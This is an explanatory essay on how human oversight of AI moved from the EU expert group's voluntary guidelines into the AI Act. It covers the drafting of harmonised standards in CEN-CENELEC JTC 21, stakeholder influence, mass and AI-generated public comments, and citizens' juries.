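In 2019, the EU's expert group listed human oversight among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI, in voluntary guidelines. The AI Act has since made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, and JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI, is drafting a standard on how to meet it. Different people decide what human oversight means at each stage.

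### The expert group's red lines

The expert group published draft guidelines on 18 December 2018 and took comments until 1 February 2019. In the draft, the group admitted that its members disagreed about a section on "critical concerns", such as governments scoring their citizens, and asked the public for views on it. More than 500 people and organisations responded to the draft. Some critics rejected the whole idea of trustworthy AI, including AlgorithmWatch in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*.

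The final text came out in April 2019, and one member, Metzinger, objected within days in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He writes that he and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and systems that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry members and others who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. Metzinger had already told the European Parliament in March 2019 that no non-negotiable red lines were left.

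The published text supports the part of his account that outsiders can check. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* found neither phrase in the final version, which discusses "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh and document. It also counted 26 industry representatives among the 52 members, and only four experts in ethics. Half the seats were enough for industry to keep a phrase out of a text that most members had to accept, though not enough to outvote everyone else.

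There is less evidence about who pushed for the change. Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he was not a neutral witness because he had helped to write passages that the group left out. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat on the group, responded to the final guidelines by urging the Commission to say what Europe's red lines were. Its analyst Daniel Leufer, quoted in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, said Access Now had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines.

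Members who opposed the red lines could have argued that an advisory group has no power to ban anything, and that a ban in a voluntary text would not stop anyone. According to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger still thought the resulting document was the best of its kind in the world.

Legislators later put into law some of the red lines that had been removed from the guidelines. The AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, and in 2026 the EU added a ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The Act doesn't cover military systems, so it doesn't restrict autonomous weapons.

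### From a value to a duty

Most of the group's requirements became duties rather than bans. The guidelines call for "human agency and oversight", where agency includes people's ability to make informed decisions about the AI systems that affect them. Article 14 of the Act covers only oversight. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. For example, a caseworker should be able to understand the housing software's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its ranking and stop it.

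The Act addresses a rejected family's agency elsewhere, through a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The city, rather than the vendor, must give the family that explanation.

Article 14 does not say how a vendor can tell that oversight is effective. A caseworker with 1,000 files and an override button has some control, but perhaps not much if she has two minutes for each file. The Act leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards, which take the following route:

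1. The Act sets a requirement, such as human oversight.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that support it. It first did so in 2023, before the Act was final, and issued an amended request in 2025.
3. Experts in JTC 21 write a draft.
4. The national standards bodies put the draft out for public enquiry. Anyone may comment, and the national bodies vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
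6. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity then applies.

An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely. If the annex links a clause about override buttons to Article 14, a regulator who thinks the button is useless has to explain why the standard isn't enough. If the link is unclear, the vendor may have to defend its whole design.

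The vendor's standard also cannot control how the city uses the software. Software with excellent controls could conform even if the city sent out every decision without looking at the ranking. To address this, the Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people.

### What the Commission checks

In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. It said they explain the law and point out problems early, but do not vote or draft standards.

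In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in the technical requirements, and how the standards fitted together.

In its final review, the Commission uses a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. This is close to the test of two assessors. In principle, the EU therefore demands a rigorous definition of each requirement, though not of trustworthiness as a whole.

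This demand is difficult for AI to meet because many systems give different outputs when they run twice on the same input, so two laboratories could follow the same instructions and get different results. Bisconti and Galisai propose that a standard should require stable measured properties rather than identical outputs. For example, if a chatbot that advises housing applicants words its answer differently each time, laboratories could ask it the same 500 questions several times, report how much its error rate varies and check that the variation stays within a stated limit.

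The checklist also calls for requirements on the product's properties rather than on the company's competence or resources. EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, concerns the company instead, because Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system.

A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

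### If the standards fail

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as standards, but they are harder to ignore because a provider that does not follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

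The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power at that stage. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

This fallback gives the committee a reason to finish, since its members would lose control of the text if the Commission took over. But the Commission would face the same question of how much oversight is enough, probably with fewer engineers to help. Its main advantage is that elected politicians can hold it to account more easily than they can a private standards body.

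### What JTC 21 is writing

JTC 21 began work in 2024 on a standard called the AI trustworthiness framework. It was to contain general requirements for trustworthiness and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders and uses, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard would have been Europe's nearest equivalent to the list in NIST's AI RMF.

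The framework now has three parts, which cover logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN also lists an earlier plan in which the second part covered accuracy and robustness. Although the framework's title still includes the word "trustworthiness", none of the current parts is meant to define it. Their contents follow separate articles of the Act.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
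|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June, published in July and cited in October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework: logging | Draft; public enquiry began in May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness framework: transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness framework: human oversight | Draft; German edition dated September |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
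| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Draft |

The list of drafts comes from ILNAS, and the date of the human oversight draft comes from DIN. The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

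CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* defines harm as damage to people's health or "interference with fundamental rights". The interference can be economic or psychological, and it counts even if the person is unaware of it. Disabled applicants whom the housing software overlooks could therefore be harmed under this definition even if they never find out.

The draft then requires the vendor to decide how much traceability suits the system's purpose. The vendor must also consider whether any harm would be irreversible and, if so, keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A family refused help in January might not lose its home until December, so deleting the logs after six months would be too soon.

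This is much more precise than a call for accountability, but it still leaves room for judgement. One assessor might consider the loss of a home irreversible, while another might point out that the family can find a new one. The logs should also allow a "sufficient account" of how the system was working, according to a note in the draft, and assessors could disagree about what is sufficient.

The drafts also depend on each other. The logging draft uses the definition of harm from the risk management draft, so a late change in one could force the committee to revisit the other.

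### Whose risks a standard covers

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting more international standards. In 2024, it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). ETUC takes part in the committee's work.

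The main obstacle is the meaning of "risk". ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for supporting the Act's quality management requirement because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems.

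Suppose the housing vendor knows that its software identifies only 40% of the disabled households in danger of losing their homes. If the vendor judges risk by its own objectives, it might consider the chance of a lawsuit, bad publicity or a lost contract. Those risks could be small if most rejected families never learn about the gap, and a rational manager might spend money on something other than fixing it. Under the Act, the manager has to start with the risk to these households, whether or not they complain.

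ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, so a conscientious vendor could end up taking the same precautions. But an assessor checking for compliance cannot assume that a vendor is conscientious, and needs to know what the vendor must do.

Companies that already use the international standard do not have to start again. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says they can use a mapping between their existing management system and the Act's obligations. The logging draft also refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that Europe is adopting. Europe seems to adopt international standards more easily when they describe techniques, such as how to record an event, than when they determine whose interests come first.

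### Delays and the fast track

The Commission originally planned to have the standards ready by August 2025. In April of that year, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026 so that the standards would reflect the state of the art and be backed by consensus.

In a commentary on the delay, Smith points to the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and to the EU's request for standards in areas where no state of the art existed. JTC 21 had to work out what effective oversight of software looks like before it could write a standard for it, whereas a committee standardising plugs can choose between designs that already work.

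In May 2025, Hallensleben (2025), who has chaired JTC 21, still expected most drafts to go to public enquiry from the third quarter of that year and to have mature content by early 2026. The logging draft did not reach public enquiry until May 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded to the delay with emergency measures aimed at delivering the standards by the end of 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, a draft that wins its enquiry vote can be published without the separate formal vote that normally follows. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC call this "an exceptional and temporary measure" and promise that JTC 21 will begin preparing a revision immediately after publication.

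A good reason to keep the second, formal vote is that it lets countries reject a text that drafters changed in response to comments at the enquiry stage. Without it, a country could vote for a draft that requires caseworkers to review every refusal and then see the requirement weakened before publication. NIST also made important changes to the AI RMF after its last comment period, but a company can ignore the AI RMF without giving up a legal advantage. An early revision would help, but by then vendors might have built their products around the first edition and have reasons to resist changes.

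CEN and CENELEC could reply that late standards also do damage. Companies would have to meet the Act's duties without an agreed way to show compliance, which is hardest for small firms without large legal departments. This argument was serious while the duties were due to start in August 2026, but it became weaker once the EU postponed them.

The first standard, EN 18286, still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to its CEN-CENELEC catalogue record. The measures did not deliver the whole set by the end of the year, since most of the standards are still drafts.

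### The new deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the high-risk duties to apply to providers and users only once standards and other support were available (ETUC, *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Slow drafting could then have delayed legal protection, and companies that disliked the rules would have had less reason to help finish the standards.

Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as judging who is eligible for public assistance, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover now start on 2 August 2028. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

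In the regulation, the EU blames the postponement on the late standards, missing guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. It argues that keeping the original date would have raised costs considerably. It also notes that standards and guidance make countries less likely to interpret the same requirement differently. However, the postponement leaves the people the Act is meant to protect without these safeguards for 16 more months.

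Some products have longer to comply. For example, a company that lawfully sold even one copy of a hiring system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This spares companies from rebuilding products they have already sold, but it also gives them a reason not to update old designs.

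The new dates leave little spare time. CEN plans to publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation, and at that pace the logging standard would gain legal effect around the start of September, three months before the duties apply. A vendor that waited for the citation would have only those three months to change and test its software. The Omnibus also gives the standards bodies more work, because the Commission must now ask them for standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together.

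### Whether committees should decide questions of rights

EU product law has relied on harmonised standards since 1985. Legislators set the essential requirements, such as product safety, and leave the technical details to standards bodies. The AI Act extends this method to fundamental rights, and critics doubt that it works there.

Soon after the Commission proposed the law, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards, because the Act's requirements were so broad. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with a background in product safety, not in discrimination or privacy, and the European Parliament cannot veto their standards. Parliament can object to a cited standard, but the Commission decides what happens next.

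The Commission answers that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes technical skill and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Bisconti and Galisai add that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare them. The choice would then pass to individual providers, who have even less of a mandate than a committee, until a court corrected them.

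The Commission also says that it checks every standard before citing it. This guards against a standard that contradicts the law, but it is a weaker safeguard when the law allows several answers. The Act requires providers to take appropriate measures against bias that could lead to discrimination, but it doesn't specify how large a gap between disabled applicants and everyone else is acceptable. A standard that allowed 5 percentage points and one that allowed 15 might both be compatible with the Act. The Commission says it is "not empowered to interfere" with technical content that meets the legal requirements, so if the limit counts as technical, JTC 21 would set it.

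Harmonised standards are voluntary, but few companies may want to ignore the committee's answer. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, and in *European AI Standards* they call the standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. A small vendor could avoid an argument with regulators by accepting the 15-point limit.

*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes three ways a standards body could handle such a question. In the housing case, they would work roughly as follows.

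| Approach | What the bias standard might require | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | A gap of no more than 10 percentage points | Nobody elected the committee to decide this |
| Follow existing consensus | "Appropriate" measures against unfair gaps | The vendor decides what is appropriate |
| Require disclosure | Tests for each group, with published results | The city may lack the skill or the will to act on them |

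They found that one major standards body had usually taken the second approach, which they argue creates a false sense of safety and only postpones the hard decision. They favour the third, which would give the information to people with the authority to decide locally.

Disclosure suits the housing case well, because a city council answers to voters and knows how many homes it has available. But a disabled applicant's chances could then depend on which city she lives in. Discrimination law would still set a minimum, although she might have to go to court to enforce it.

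Legislators can also settle some of these conflicts. To measure the gap for disabled applicants, the city has to know who is disabled, which is sensitive information. In the Omnibus, the EU allowed users of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they must restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Elected politicians decided how to balance privacy against fairness in this case, but they did not say how large a gap is acceptable.

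If committees do make such choices, the people affected have a strong interest in seeing how. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the process was not transparent enough. The group cited two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016 and found an overriding public interest in access to them in 2024.

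The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to preparatory documents. Without the drafts and minutes, readers of the final standard could see the 15-point limit but not who had argued for a 5-point limit.

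In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she suggested ways the Commission could encourage standards bodies to be more open.

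## Who takes part, and whether comments change the text

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the experts on JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that brought the complaint, had already tried to count the experts by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles or were described as members in other people's posts. It found 143.

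### Who writes the European standards

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) sorts most of the 143 by employer.

| Group | People | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the sample. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in it, while most European companies had one. The group saw no reason to think its method favoured any kind of member. That seems optimistic, since consultants have more to gain from advertising a committee seat than civil servants do. The sample was also incomplete. The Commission put the membership at more than 200 at the time, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts it at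 more than 300.

The standards bodies have not published their own count. The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. When the Ombudsman investigated, CEN and CENELEC said they keep people informed through channels including a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. They said this was more than is usual for other standards.

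The European Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission accepted that industry supplied most of the participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

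Both answers could be true of much the same committee, because much depends on how consultants are classified. If Corporate Europe Observatory had counted the 24 consultants in its sample as independents, company employees would have made up only 38% of the sample. Members who care about inclusiveness also had more reason to answer the questionnaire, so those who replied may differ from those who didn't. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on the members' platform. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists the survey's topics, from gender balance to familiarity with fundamental rights, but gives no figures.

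National bodies cast the votes, and civil society is less well represented in them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society had 2 of the 89 members of the British AI committee and about 4% of the French one. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described experts from different countries defending each other's comments while working for the same company. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed just over ten people and does not name several of them, so these accounts are evidence that some companies coordinate experts across national committees, but not of how common this is.

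Large companies do not always get the standard they want. One of the group's sources said that American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The committee wrote EN 18286 instead, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that the delay suited the companies.

Small-business and consumer groups also hold some useful positions. According to the European Commission, an association of small businesses leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

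### Which countries are active in SC 42

Even less is public about the experts on the international committee, SC 42. The most specific figure is that more than 100 Chinese experts have registered with it, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026), a report from a project that keeps a European standards expert in China. Chinese experts lead the working groups on data and on computational approaches, and in early 2025 a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee.

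China has only one vote, but its many experts can influence the text earlier, when working groups write it. China can send people to every group, while a small country with two experts has to choose which drafts to work on.

It is hard to say how far China outnumbers other countries in SC 42 without the same figure for each. SESEC reports that 29 of the 100 or more delegates at the November 2025 meeting of SC 42's parent committee were Chinese, but the meeting was in Chengdu, and hosts usually find it easier to attend. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* identifies China as the most active participant across ISO and IEC as a whole, whose work covers far more than AI.

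The ITU describes participation in AI standards as "skewed", and mentions civil society, small firms and many Global South delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said large technology companies dominate SC 42 more than they dominate JTC 21. The Observatory's only figures on ISO's participants come from a 2004 study, long before SC 42 existed. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants and NGOs 3%.

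### Who answered NIST

NIST posts the comments it receives, so anyone can read the 106 responses to its 2021 request and count how many came from companies, government bodies, universities or non-profits. The NIST page on taking part in the AI RMF does not give these totals. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do the same count with that committee's comments.

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described three of the responses. NASA wanted NIST to ask cloud providers not to use customers' data to improve their services unless the customer agreed. Deloitte wanted the new framework to borrow from existing ones. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy and government contractor, submitted the risk management framework it already used for its own AI projects. Three well-known organisations in one news story are not a representative sample, but Booz Allen's response illustrates an advantage that large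 organisations have at this stage. If NIST had adopted its framework, the company would have had little to change.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that the same thing happens in European committees. Drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, he said, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame". This can put groups such as tenants' associations at a disadvantage, because they are unlikely to have a policy on AI risk management ready to send.

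### What it costs to take part

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied why so few civil society groups take part. For *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) interviewed committee members and civil society groups, and held a workshop for groups with relevant expertise. The sample was small, and Galvagna calls the research inconclusive, but interviewees with different perspectives described the same obstacles.

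Groups outside the process mentioned time more than any other obstacle. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC, estimated that following one standard takes between two and ten hours a month, with the most needed when the committee resolves comments. JTC 21 has been working on nine documents to support the AI Act. Following all nine at their busiest would take 90 hours a month, more than half of a full-time job. A new AI standard can take about five years. None of the groups that answered a small survey was certain it could spare the time for even one standard.

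Missing a few meetings can waste the effort already spent. Other experts take regular participants more seriously, and some of ANEC's national counterparts lost their good standing under their standards body's rules because they missed meetings. Newcomers also have to learn the jargon and the procedure. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

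The EU pays for some participation, but its main grants go to one organisation for each type of interest, such as consumers or workers. To qualify, an organisation needs mandates from groups in at least two-thirds of the member states, so a disability charity that works in one city would not qualify. Nobody at Galvagna's workshop met that condition.

Some groups have not been interested. ANEC asked 15 organisations that specialise in AI policy how they would reword vague requirements in the AI Act, and none replied. Saint-Aubin thought that even with more money, unions would struggle to find people willing to do the work.

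A committee can miss things when these groups are absent. Ansgar Koene, who chaired an IEEE group on algorithmic bias, said that participants without a computing background had prompted annexes on cultural differences and on how different countries' laws treat bias. They also identified affected people whom the engineers had overlooked.

### Whether comments change binding rules

The best evidence on whether comments change the text comes from American regulation, where an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and then issues a final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared the proposals, comments and final texts of more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001, which had attracted nearly 1,700 comments, more than half from business. They examined whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule shifted in that direction.

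They found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and that this influence grew with business's share of the comments. Other commenters had no comparable influence. *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (Golden 1998), a smaller study of 11 rules, had found no undue business influence, even though businesses sent many of the comments.

The 2006 result does not prove that agencies favour business for its own sake. Companies can often afford lawyers and engineers, so their comments may contain better evidence about what a rule would cost, and agencies might respond to that evidence whoever sent it. In that case, a charity with no research budget would still lose out, but the remedy would be to pay for the research rather than to make officials more neutral. The rules studied also averaged only about 50 comments each, so the finding may not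 apply to famous disputes.

Later work suggests that comments are only one way to influence a rule. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Yackee (2012) found that contacts between interest groups and agencies before a proposal appears can shape the rule and can keep an issue off the agenda altogether. A study that starts with the published proposal would miss this. If a company persuades an agency to leave something out of the first draft, the company has nothing to object to later, so the comments won't show its influence.

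### Whether the findings apply to standards

These results may not apply to NIST or JTC 21. American agencies have to respond to significant comments on a binding rule, and a court can strike the rule down if they don't. NIST promised to consider comments on the AI RMF, which is voluntary, so a company that felt ignored could decline to use it. That could give companies less reason to fight over the wording. It could also give them more influence, because NIST needs them to adopt the framework.

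In JTC 21, a company can influence the text through a national delegation as well as through comments, so a study of comments alone would underestimate the company's influence. Harmonised standards also have legal effects that the AI RMF lacks, so their wording matters more. Many disputes about trustworthy AI also don't fit on a scale from less regulation to more, since someone who asks NIST to separate security from resilience may want neither.

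Nobody appears to have published a study that classifies the comments on an AI standard and systematically compares them with the final text. The AI RMF would be a good subject. Two researchers could independently classify each request in the comments on the March 2022 draft, check whether NIST granted it in the August draft, and compare the success rates of companies, universities and charities. They would have to separate corrections of typing errors from requests that someone might oppose, or a group that sent many small corrections would look powerful. The four comments that can be matched with the August draft all come from one company, Avanade, and are too few to establish a success rate.

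For European standards, there are only individual recollections of how comments changed the text. Saint-Aubin told Galvagna that ETUC's suggestions on a 60-page standard appeared in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC recalled working on one standard for six years and changing a single line. Such small changes may be normal, since David Filip, who led an ISO group on AI trustworthiness, said that even industry experts are lucky if one to three lines of a finished standard are theirs. One line could also matter a great deal if it changed "should" to "shall".

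A standard for lifts is a clearer example of unequal influence. The drafters, mostly from five large manufacturers, set the colour contrast of the buttons too low for people with poor eyesight. Giovannini took part but could not prevent this. The Commission then refused to cite the standard because it did not meet the accessibility requirements. The Commission's review can therefore correct a committee's mistake, at least when the law is clear enough to show it.

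### Why the number of comments means little

A comment period attracts people who know about it, care about the subject and have time to write. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report for NIST that commenters "widely agreed" that AI agents present new security threats. But people who answer a question about the security of agents are more likely than most to worry about these threats or to sell protection against them, so their agreement is not an estimate of what the public thinks.

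The number of comments also doesn't measure the quality of the reasons. Suppose the city consults residents on its housing software and receives 900 copies of a letter praising faster decisions, along with one comment from a statistician pointing out that the software overlooks disabled households more often than others. The 900 letters give only one reason, and the statistician gives another that might change the decision. The city should still take note of the letters, since they suggest that many residents are tired of waiting.

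In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the US Environmental Protection Agency and found the agency generally less responsive to them than to other comments. This disappoints organisers but is defensible if the agency is looking for new evidence and arguments.

It also limits the damage from fake comments. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, using real people's names, often without their consent. One student who opposed repeal had submitted 7.7 million under invented names. A count of the comments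 would mainly have measured each side's ability to generate them with software.

### Comments written by AI

Most of those fakes repeated the same phrases, which made them easier to detect. AI removes that clue because it can word every comment differently. In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the proposal. Weiss then withdrew them. In a test, people trying to tell his comments from human ones did about as well as they would have by guessing, even though GPT-2 writes far worse than current models.

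In June 2025, the board of Southern California's regional air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that many came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for comment campaigns. Agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written. It is unclear whether the comments changed the result, because board members may have had other reasons to vote against the rules. But the false names still misled officials into believing that particular residents held views they had never expressed.

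Using AI to write a comment is not dishonest in itself. A carer who has seen the housing office lose three applications could describe what happened and ask a chatbot to turn it into a proposed clause with a line number. This could lower the barriers of jargon and time that Galvagna's interviewees described. The committee would need to know that the carer is real and approved the comment, but who chose the words matters much less.

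The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2021 that agencies use software to group identical comments and consider posting only one example from each group. It also advised them on handling comments sent in someone else's name. Grouping saves staff time but works less well when an AI system has reworded each comment. Contacting a random sample of senders, a larger version of the Californian check, would be slower but harder to defeat.

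Standards committees are partly protected from mass commenting because countries vote on the text, so 20,000 comments do not add a vote. But anyone in a member country can comment during a European public enquiry, and someone has to read the comments. In late 2025, ETUC reported that JTC 21's experts were reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft on risk management alone. The committee had also just adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. A few thousand plausible but empty comments could use up the time the experts would otherwise spend on the charity's objection.

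### Attempts to make participation more equal

Europe's main remedy is to fund four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The European Commission gives them about €4.2 million a year in total. The operating grant for ETUC, which represents workers, averages €366,000 and has to cover standards in every field, not only AI. The Commission's evaluation found that the funding offsets most of the organisations' costs and that they now take part in more technical work. However, the environmental group seems to monitor the AI standards without joining the technical discussions, and all four still lack a vote in CEN and CENELEC.

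Some of this money helps people who never attend a meeting. ETUC circulates drafts to national unions, and Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress told Galvagna that this lets her contribute when she has time. After a training session she organised with ETUC, several of her colleagues became interested enough to attend a workshop on standards. The EU also pays individual experts through StandICT grants, which can help a specialist from a small charity join one of the national delegations that vote on standards.

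Corporate Europe Observatory proposed publishing the experts' affiliations and requiring consultants to name their clients, under rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but a weak one for keeping affiliations secret, because a company can declare an interest and still take part. It is too early to say whether the European Ombudsman's suggestions to the Commission will make the standards bodies more open.

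Funding and disclosure still leave the discussion to people who want to take part. A citizens' jury instead recruits a small group chosen to reflect the population, pays them to attend and gives them time to question experts. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two five-day juries of 18 people each, held in Coventry and Manchester in 2019. The jurors considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation. They generally preferred accuracy to explanations in the two medical cases, but in the other two they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

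Britain's data protection regulator used the juries' findings when it prepared guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI decisions. The guidance, published in 2020, tells organisations to consider the setting in which they use AI. Thirty-six jurors are too few to estimate national opinion precisely, and the organisers' choice of experts and examples may have influenced them. But they had spent a week hearing evidence, and the regulator learned their reasons as well as their votes. The city could convene a similar jury on its housing software, including people who have applied for housing aid, for much less than it would cost to follow nine standards for five years.
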